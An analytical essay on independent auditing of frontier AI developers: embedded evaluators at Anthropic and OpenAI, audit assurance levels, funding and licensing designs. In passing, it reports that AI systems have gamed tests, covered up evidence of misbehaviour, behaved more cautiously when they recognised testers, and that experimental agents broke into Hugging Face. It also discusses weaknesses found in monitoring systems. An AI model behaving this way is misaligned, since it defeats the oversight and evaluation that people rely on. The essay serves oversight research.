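Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR's team had started, and compared the team to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six METR employees equipment and workspace. OpenAI's version, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, followed on 16 November.

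| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff; other organisations have less access | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Comparable to an employee's | Limited to what each agreed assessment covers |
| Time | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce's pilot, four months for Apollo's |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but may require narrow redactions | OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

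Anthropic may interpret "narrow" broadly. Three weeks after Anthropic used the word, METR published the assessment from which the company had removed most of the best evidence. That assessment began two months before the October announcement, so it may have run under different terms, and METR's next report will be a better test.

OpenAI's four assessors have different tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo will examine whether training rewards a model for subverting its developer's controls, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can choose its own priorities within that run.

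Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that Goodfire turned down an acquisition offer from OpenAI of over $5 billion, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence but also that OpenAI may be a future buyer.

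Transluce has published unusually detailed terms for its pilot with OpenAI. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model scores well without doing the task. They will see a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and pays for computing power but does not pay Transluce.

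Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. This is a large gap because the models that broke into Hugging Face in July were experimental. Under such a rule, an evaluator who found the danger beforehand could have warned the committee but not the public.

Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Readers can then draw their own conclusions from the refusals, which partly solves a problem Buck describes. If an assessor fills gaps in the evidence with its best guess, a developer hiding something worse than that guess does better by refusing access. If the assessor assumes the worst, the developer can tell its staff that the assessor doesn't know what it is talking about.

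Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce's plan for a fuller assessment in early 2027 gives that expectation some support.

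### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Access to employees is useful only if they feel free to talk. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI says that an investigation found they had broken its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety.

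According to Korbak, talking to METR was part of the job, and the company objected to how it was done. The two accounts may be compatible, since an employee could break a confidentiality rule while talking to an evaluator the company had invited. Without the messages, an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable rule or punished candour. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

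The rules that OpenAI and Apollo agreed on five weeks later strictly limit informal tips from employees. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

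Requiring confirmation guards against employees' mistakes, and auditors in other fields also look for evidence beyond someone's word. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system does not cover some agents, and only four people know about the gap. Asking OpenAI to confirm it would almost identify the engineer.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

METR also briefly investigated the July break-in, covering the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR spent about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI on the work, using a model from the family involved in the attack.

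METR could have afforded the bill, which was less than 1% of the money it had just raised, but many smaller evaluators could not. If investigations like this cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in model use, an evaluator without help from the developer or a rich donor may have to read far fewer of the records.

The choice of model is a bigger concern. METR warned in October that AI systems had started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. If related models share that tendency, one might overlook or play down another's misbehaviour. An investigator could test for this by giving a random sample of the same records to people, or to another developer's model, and comparing the findings.

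METR's inquiry covered one incident, which also limited what it could reveal. California's investigators could ask about OpenAI's whole record and, by the state's account, learned of more than 80 losses of control.

### What outsiders caught and missed

Outside evaluators have quickly found serious weaknesses in the systems meant to catch misbehaving agents. One METR employee found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring and security systems in three weeks, and the pair who attacked OpenAI's monitoring system also found a number of them. Since so few people found these in so little time, others probably remain.

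Evaluators have also corrected a developer's reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed the section on models automating research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the argument did not support its conclusion. METR later updated its review because it expected a revised report. In 2025, TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR had little time to test OpenAI's o3 model, yet METR still noticed the model's tendency to manipulate tests in its own favour.

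No public account shows that any of these findings delayed a release. The findings may have prompted repairs, but the evaluators had no power to require them.

The Hugging Face incident is the clearest case in which outside testing did not prevent harm. METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. Apollo Research tested the same model for deception, scheming and sabotage, and its *Scheming research* dates the results to 9 July. The Hugging Face break-in also happened in July. Apollo argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that nobody could have caught the incident by testing a final version, because it arose much earlier in development.

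METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had already taken a better approach. It assessed the risk from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models. But the assessment period ended on 16 March, about four months before the break-in.

### Few standards and a short shelf life

Unlike accountants, evaluators of frontier models have to decide for themselves how much evidence is enough. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare, and that small changes in a question's wording can change a model's score. A developer whose model fails a test can therefore argue that the test was flawed, and is sometimes right.

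Evaluators have begun to write standards for parts of their work. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities, which covers what a test measures and how the result affected the developer's decisions. Transluce will describe its working conditions at OpenAI according to a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Both standards would make an evaluation easier to judge, but neither settles how dangerous a model may be.

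As early as 2024, OpenAI's Lama Ahmad saw no clear framework for deciding which evaluators to trust, and on which subjects, according to a workshop report by Princeton CITP, a university centre on technology policy. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) still reported questions about the field's science and independence.

Results also go out of date quickly. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report covered models as of 15 July and appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks later. If Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier rate, they improved about as much in those 16 weeks as they previously had in seven months. METR had already published a pre-release evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, in September.

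A test can also stop distinguishing between models once they solve nearly all of its tasks. If one model solves 40% of the tasks and its successor solves 98%, the evaluator can see that the second is better. If the next model also solves 98%, the evaluator cannot tell whether it is slightly or vastly better, and has to write harder tasks before the following model arrives.

### When the model recognises the tester

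An AI model may behave more carefully when it appears to be under audit, even if no one at the company intends it, much as a factory may tidy up before an auditor arrives. In August 2026 Transluce reported an experiment in which researchers gave models the same tasks but varied the identity of the user. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI laboratory, and the reasoning behind them was longer and more critical.

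The effects were small on average, but a small effect can matter a great deal when the evaluator is looking for something rare. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of tasks for an ordinary customer and in 0.5% for someone it identifies as a tester. An evaluator who runs 200 tasks has a 2% chance of seeing no misbehaviour if the model treats them as a customer (0.98²⁰⁰) and a 37% chance if it treats them as a tester (0.995²⁰⁰), which makes them about 20 times as likely to miss the problem.

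Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this is no longer visible in newer models and that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem. An evaluator who finds no mention of a test in the reasoning therefore can't conclude that the model behaved naturally.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants evaluators to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being watched. Steinhardt objects that sampling ordinary use won't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, because records of ordinary use show how often a model already misbehaves, and staged tests can explore situations that have not yet come up. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will use both kinds of evidence, which Apollo could not do if it received only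 a finished model.

### Capture and access

Embedded evaluators may come to see the company as its employees do. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The study of supplier factories gives this worry some support, since auditors reported fewer violations when a member of their team had visited the factory before.

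Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR was too close to Anthropic even before it began working inside the company. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

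The hardest point to answer is that evaluators depend on developers for access. A bank examiner works for a regulator, and the bank cannot dismiss the examiner. METR doesn't need Anthropic's fees, but it needs Anthropic's permission, and an evaluator's work loses much of its value without access. Buck finds this concerning, although he says Redwood depends less on such relationships than other assessors do.

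However, staying outside a company limits what evaluators can check. Apollo argues that some of the worst risks may appear while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and that many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. An outsider who has only the finished model cannot check whether monitors cover every agent or what staff do when an alarm goes off. Even Chiodo, who fears that auditors will be too friendly with the companies they audit, thinks a million documents are useless without access to people.

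Developers also have some reason to be careful about which evaluators they give access to. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator that held a developer's training secrets would be a more attractive target.

METR does not appear to have been captured by Anthropic so far. It publicly reported that the company had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, and it disclosed how much evidence the company had removed. But METR also agreed that the risk was low, so its criticism did Anthropic little harm. A stronger test will come when an embedded evaluator concludes that a developer should delay a profitable model, and the developer must decide whether to renew the evaluator's access.

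## Audit designs proposed for frontier AI

Most proposals for auditing frontier AI borrow an institution from another industry, such as Gujarat's system of assigning pollution auditors to companies or the US regulator that inspects accounting firms. Those institutions had hundreds of companies to audit and many past failures to learn from, whereas frontier AI has a handful of leading developers, and the catastrophes that most worry legislators have not happened.

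### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most detailed design. Its auditor would use non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims, and judge the developer's practices against regulations and industry best practice. An Illinois auditor has to check only section 10 and the developer's own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass in Illinois and fail this audit. But Brundage and colleagues concede that nobody has yet agreed on detailed criteria for judging practices this way.

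The proposed audits would cover the whole company, because a developer's public chatbot may be well controlled while an internal model has more permissions and fewer safeguards. An audit limited to released products would have missed the experimental models that broke into Hugging Face.

Each audit would have one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how far to trust it.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor could catch | What could still escape |
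|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice; hidden models |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, training logs, internal records and staff interviews | Sloppy practice and cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
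| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, and any process or decision | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-4 infeasible, though they thought heavy investment might make it possible by late 2027. AAL-4 is meant for uses such as verifying a US-China agreement, where each side would suspect the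 other of cheating.

The levels would fix a problem with ordinary limited assurance, where two reports can use the same words after very different amounts of work. However, they mainly describe time and access, and nobody has measured the detection rate at any level. A 2025 Anthropic experiment provides a little evidence that access matters. Researchers there trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only query the model, failed.

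METR's ongoing, employee-like access at Anthropic has some features of AAL-3. But AAL-3 also requires several accredited auditors and an oversight body that receives their unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself, and no such body exists.

The design follows eight principles: the risks in scope, the whole-company view, levels of assurance, access, continuous monitoring, independent expertise, rigour and clear reporting. Continuous monitoring would greatly change current practice. An audit conclusion would lapse when the developer changed something the conclusion depended on. Auditors might review a company's governance once or twice a year, examine major releases and incidents as they happen, and use software to watch for daily changes.

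If a developer refused access without good reason, the auditor would draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. This rule works only if a neutral party decides which refusals are reasonable, so Brundage and colleagues propose arbitration.

### AVERI and its donors

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) alongside the paper. AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026). It is a think tank that plans some pilots but does not intend to sell audits.

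AVERI avoids taking cash from frontier developers but accepts free credits for using their models, according to TBPN Digest's interview summary, *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that no single donor provides most of the institute's money, and he lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab as having offered credits. Donors include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that could benefit if audits became standard, and current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers, some of whom presumably own shares in those companies.

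These ties are weaker than an audit firm's dependence on a client's fee. But AVERI wants to shape the standards for audits, and those standards will affect the costs of developers and insurers. Some of the paper's other contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work from its recommendations.

### Pooled fees and assigned auditors

Developers could pay into a common fund that chooses and pays the auditors. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and rotate assessors after a set period. Six contributions of $10 million would pay for 60 AAL-2 audits at $1 million each, so the levy could be much smaller and still fund audits of every leading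 developer.

The fund is meant to stop developers from buying leniency. It is better supported by evidence than most alternatives, because Gujarat's randomised experiment also used a central pool. But that experiment combined the pool with random assignment and backchecks, and Koivula and Tlaie propose neither.

The fund also needs reliable contributors. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund, but the forum is an industry body, and a developer that disliked an assessment could stop paying. A compulsory fee, like the one that supports the PCAOB, would prevent this. Illinois will charge large developers for its agency's work, and the state could extend that charge to cover audits.

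The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes one independent body to handle both funding and accreditation, because developers now evaluate themselves or choose their evaluators. Brundage and colleagues called for progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to clients paying their auditors. Yet in the largest deal announced since that call, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly.

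### Six developers and three auditors

Random assignment and reputation both work less well in a small market. Suppose a law covers six developers and only three firms can audit them, while another market has 450 factories and 30 auditors, close to the scale of Gujarat's experiment. In both markets, a fund assigns clients at random each year, and one client in five has a serious problem. A weak auditor detects 30% of problems, and one in ten of those it misses later becomes public.

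| | 450 factories, 30 auditors | 6 developers, 3 auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Clients per auditor | 15 | 2 |
| Chance that an auditor gets the same client again within three years | 10% | 70% |
| Time for an auditor to face ten real problems | 3.3 years | 25 years |
| Average time between a weak auditor's public failures | 5 years | 36 years |

Random assignment still prevents a developer from dismissing its auditor. But an auditor will probably be assigned to the same developer again soon, so the developer can reward leniency with easy cooperation next time or punish strictness with delays. Each developer also supplies about a sixth of the fund's money, which gives it much more influence than one factory among 450.

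The last two rows show why reputation is a weak check on auditors. An auditor with two clients encounters an average of 0.4 real problems a year. The weak auditor misses 0.28 problems a year, and 0.028 of those become public, or about one every 36 years, which is too slow for customers and investors to learn which auditor is good.

An auditor with few clients also has less reputation to lose. In the client-pays example, a client was worth 100 and an honest report had an expected cost of 50. If an auditor caught hiding a problem would lose all its clients, a firm with 15 clients should report the problem when the chance of being caught is above 3.3% (50/1,500), while a firm with two should report it only when the chance is above 25% (50/200). An accounting firm with thousands of other clients would have more to lose, which is an argument for letting such firms lead audits and hire specialists.

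The small number of developers also complicates independence rules. Brundage and colleagues report that other fields often consider an auditor's independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. A firm that audited all six developers for equal fees and did nothing else would get about 17% from each. The evaluator FAR.AI sets a stricter limit in *We are committed to transparency*, capping its combined revenue from all for-profit AI developers at 10% of its total. A specialist can meet that limit only if donors, governments or other customers provide the rest.

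### Repeating the auditor's work

One advantage of a small market is that a public body could check every audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. Repeating six AAL-2 audits would cost at least $6 million a year. If the repeats exposed 80% of false passes, an auditor with two clients would lose an expected 160 by issuing a false pass and 50 by reporting the problem, so even a firm with little reputation at stake would do better to report it.

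The evidence from Gujarat's backchecks is encouraging, but it applies less well to AI because models change quickly. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges could return to the same chimney within days. To allow a similar check, an AI developer would have to preserve the exact version the auditor tested, along with its filters and tools.

Two honest auditors could also reach different results by chance. A model that completes a dangerous task on 10% of attempts has a 12% chance of failing all of the first 20 (0.9²⁰). The public body would therefore need to compare the auditors' methods and records before accusing anyone. It could not easily repeat an interview about a company's safety culture, and every repeated check would give more people access to the developer's secrets.

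Because there are too few real failures to judge auditors by, the public body could also plant flaws in a test model or a set of records and count how many each auditor finds. Anthropic's hidden-goal experiment worked similarly. The body would learn more about an auditor from a dozen planted flaws in a few weeks than from 25 years of ordinary audits, although planted flaws might be easier to find than real ones.

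### An inspector for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues also want a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB to set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work and punish serious violations. It could pay higher salaries than a government agency, and several governments could appoint its board so that no single government controlled it. Many of its directors would come from outside both AI and auditing.

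Such a board would check the evaluators themselves, which no one does now. Studies of the PCAOB give fairly good evidence that inspection makes auditors report more problems, but the audit firm BF Borgers kept its registration for about five years after inspectors first found its work deficient. Removing an AI auditor would be even harder if only three firms could do the work, because the market would lose a third of its capacity.

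Confidentiality would also be harder to protect. The PCAOB can describe a deficient audit without naming the client, because the client could be one of thousands. With six frontier developers, a few technical details might identify the company, so a board overseeing AI audits would have to publish less or persuade developers to accept more exposure.

The industry and the US administration might settle on something closer to FINRA, the industry-funded body that supervises American brokers under the SEC, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026). FINRA has thousands of member firms, and a body with six members would find it much harder to discipline one that paid a large share of its budget and employed many of the experts it needed.

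### Professional licences

Licensing is meant to keep incompetent auditors out. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance, evaluation, standards or training. The interviewees broadly agreed that an assurance professional needs technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each is needed and who should issue certificates.

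The paper's seven recommendations include certification tracks for different specialisms, public support for training, and both general standards and standards for particular kinds of AI. It also calls for strong professional norms. It describes certification as "not a silver bullet", and some interviewees felt that standards often narrow what an assessor examines.

Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting individuals in several tiers, with specialisms such as biosecurity, and recruiting academics who already have the technical skills. The think tank interface wants the EU's AI Office to accredit evaluators and wants governments to help create a market for evaluation through grants and competitions. Public money would be useful because, as Brundage and colleagues estimate, only a few hundred people worked full-time on frontier AI safety evaluation in early 2026.

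The evidence for licensing is weak. Fifteen interviews can show what practitioners want, but not whether licensed auditors find more problems. Gujarat's audit teams needed relevant degrees and regular recertification, but their reports were still unreliable. Licensing might work better if auditors could lose their licences after failing a backcheck.

### Competing private regulators

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a "regulatory market". The government would set the required outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them, and each AI company would have to buy regulatory services from one of these regulators. Hadfield and Clark hope competition would produce better methods than a government could devise, while the threat of losing a licence would keep the private regulators strict.

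The advocacy group Fathom promotes voluntary audits. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets safety standards and companies can choose to be checked by licensed independent verification organizations, like those California will designate. Fathom wants these organizations to test models, not just confirm that developers keep their promises. Such testing would fill the largest gap in Illinois's audit.

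Companies would seek certification because it would bring clearer liability, access to insurance and a market advantage, according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*. A court would presume that a certified company had met a heightened standard of care, unless the other side proved otherwise.

Legal protection would make a certificate valuable even if the audit behind it was poor. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad liability shield in exchange for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) also warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

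Nobody has tested a regulatory market for frontier AI, and the closest evidence is discouraging. New York garages that inspected cars passed more of them when they had more competitors nearby. A government could revoke the licence of a private regulator whose clients caused too many accidents, but that method is useless for a catastrophe that must not happen even once. The government would have to judge private regulators by near misses and repeated tests, which requires much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

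A good test also needs consequences. In November 2026 Miranda Bogen, who wrote the survey of AI assessment methods and co-wrote *Going pro?*, called for audits that can change what companies do (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). Fathom finds that current plans differ widely on the consequences. A federal discussion draft would let attorneys general ask a court to stop a dangerous deployment. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block or deter such a deployment after a bad assessment, while OpenAI's plan gives the government an advisory role.

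### Insurers as buyers

An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to want honest audits. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of a German boiler explosion in 1865, after which more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. The association became the first TÜV, a type of inspection body that now certifies products from cars to medical devices.

Insurance works best when accidents are common enough for insurers to price and small enough for them to pay for. Suppose an AI developer has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, its policy pays at most $500 million, and a $1 million audit would halve the risk. Society would save an expected $5 million a year, but the insurer would save only $250,000, so it would not buy the audit.

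Brundage and colleagues accept that insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing it. They report that some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related harm from their policies, and want governments to decide quickly which exclusions to allow. Koivula and Tlaie add that clear liability laws must come first, since a company needs little insurance against harm it does not have to pay for.

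The record of cyber insurance also suggests caution, since many of those insurers relied on questionnaires.

### Testing by governments

A government could test models itself, so that developers don't pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, making it larger than any private evaluator they list. Government testers can also use classified weapons information that a private firm may never see.

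Tech Policy Press's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* criticises the plan and points to drug regulation, where companies must run clinical trials under the Food and Drug Administration's rules. Because the companies run the trials, this example supports strict public rules more than government testing. The analogy is also imperfect because an approved drug stays the same, while a developer may change a model within weeks.

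Kalev and Dobbin's comparison of government reviews with lawsuits offers some support for public inspectors. But New York City's regulator missed most of the potential violations that state auditors found in published bias audits, so public inspectors will not necessarily catch most violations. A government that buys a developer's models, or wants its country to lead in AI, may also hesitate to publish a bad result.

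### Mandate first or standards first?

Opponents of early mandates worry that a law would lock in methods nobody has validated. Brundage and colleagues, who support auditing, acknowledge that traditional standards change over years while AI changes within months, and that companies learn to satisfy whatever an auditor measures. A clean report from a weak auditor can also do harm if customers rely on it instead of asking their own questions. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) favours developing evaluation science, best practice and tools alongside longer-term standards.

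Supporters of mandates reply that a serious audit market will not form without a mandate. Few American companies buy the financial controls audit unless they have to. Kahn reports that Brundage hopes business customers, investors and insurers will demand AI audits, but a developer such as Safe Superintelligence, which does not focus on selling products, faces little of that pressure. In early 2026 Brundage and colleagues found that Meta, Mistral and xAI had cooperated less consistently with outside assessors than OpenAI and Anthropic had.

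Voluntary assessment has still grown faster than this argument implies. METR has raised large sums, and two leading developers gave evaluators access before any law required it. But donations fund much of this work, and the developers can withdraw that access.

Governments could begin by requiring audits of the AI they buy for sensitive uses such as health and defense, which Brundage and colleagues recommend. This would create some demand for audits while auditors improve their methods, though it would not cover developers that don't sell to governments.

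In the Carnegie Endowment's November report on SB 53, Ziosi et al. describe the same dilemma. Acting early may entrench bad policies, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They expect California's approach to depend for years on its first decisions, including which companies to cover, how detailed safety frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Of those first decisions, the one on framework detail matters most for a future audit, because an auditor can't show that a developer broke a vague promise.

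A rule that gives auditors access to records and staff should stay useful longer than one that prescribes a test, because auditors must keep using a prescribed test even if it turns out to be a bad one. New York City prescribed a calculation, and its auditors still have to use it. Illinois left the method open, so its law is less likely to keep a bad test in use but more likely to let the first auditors choose an easy one.
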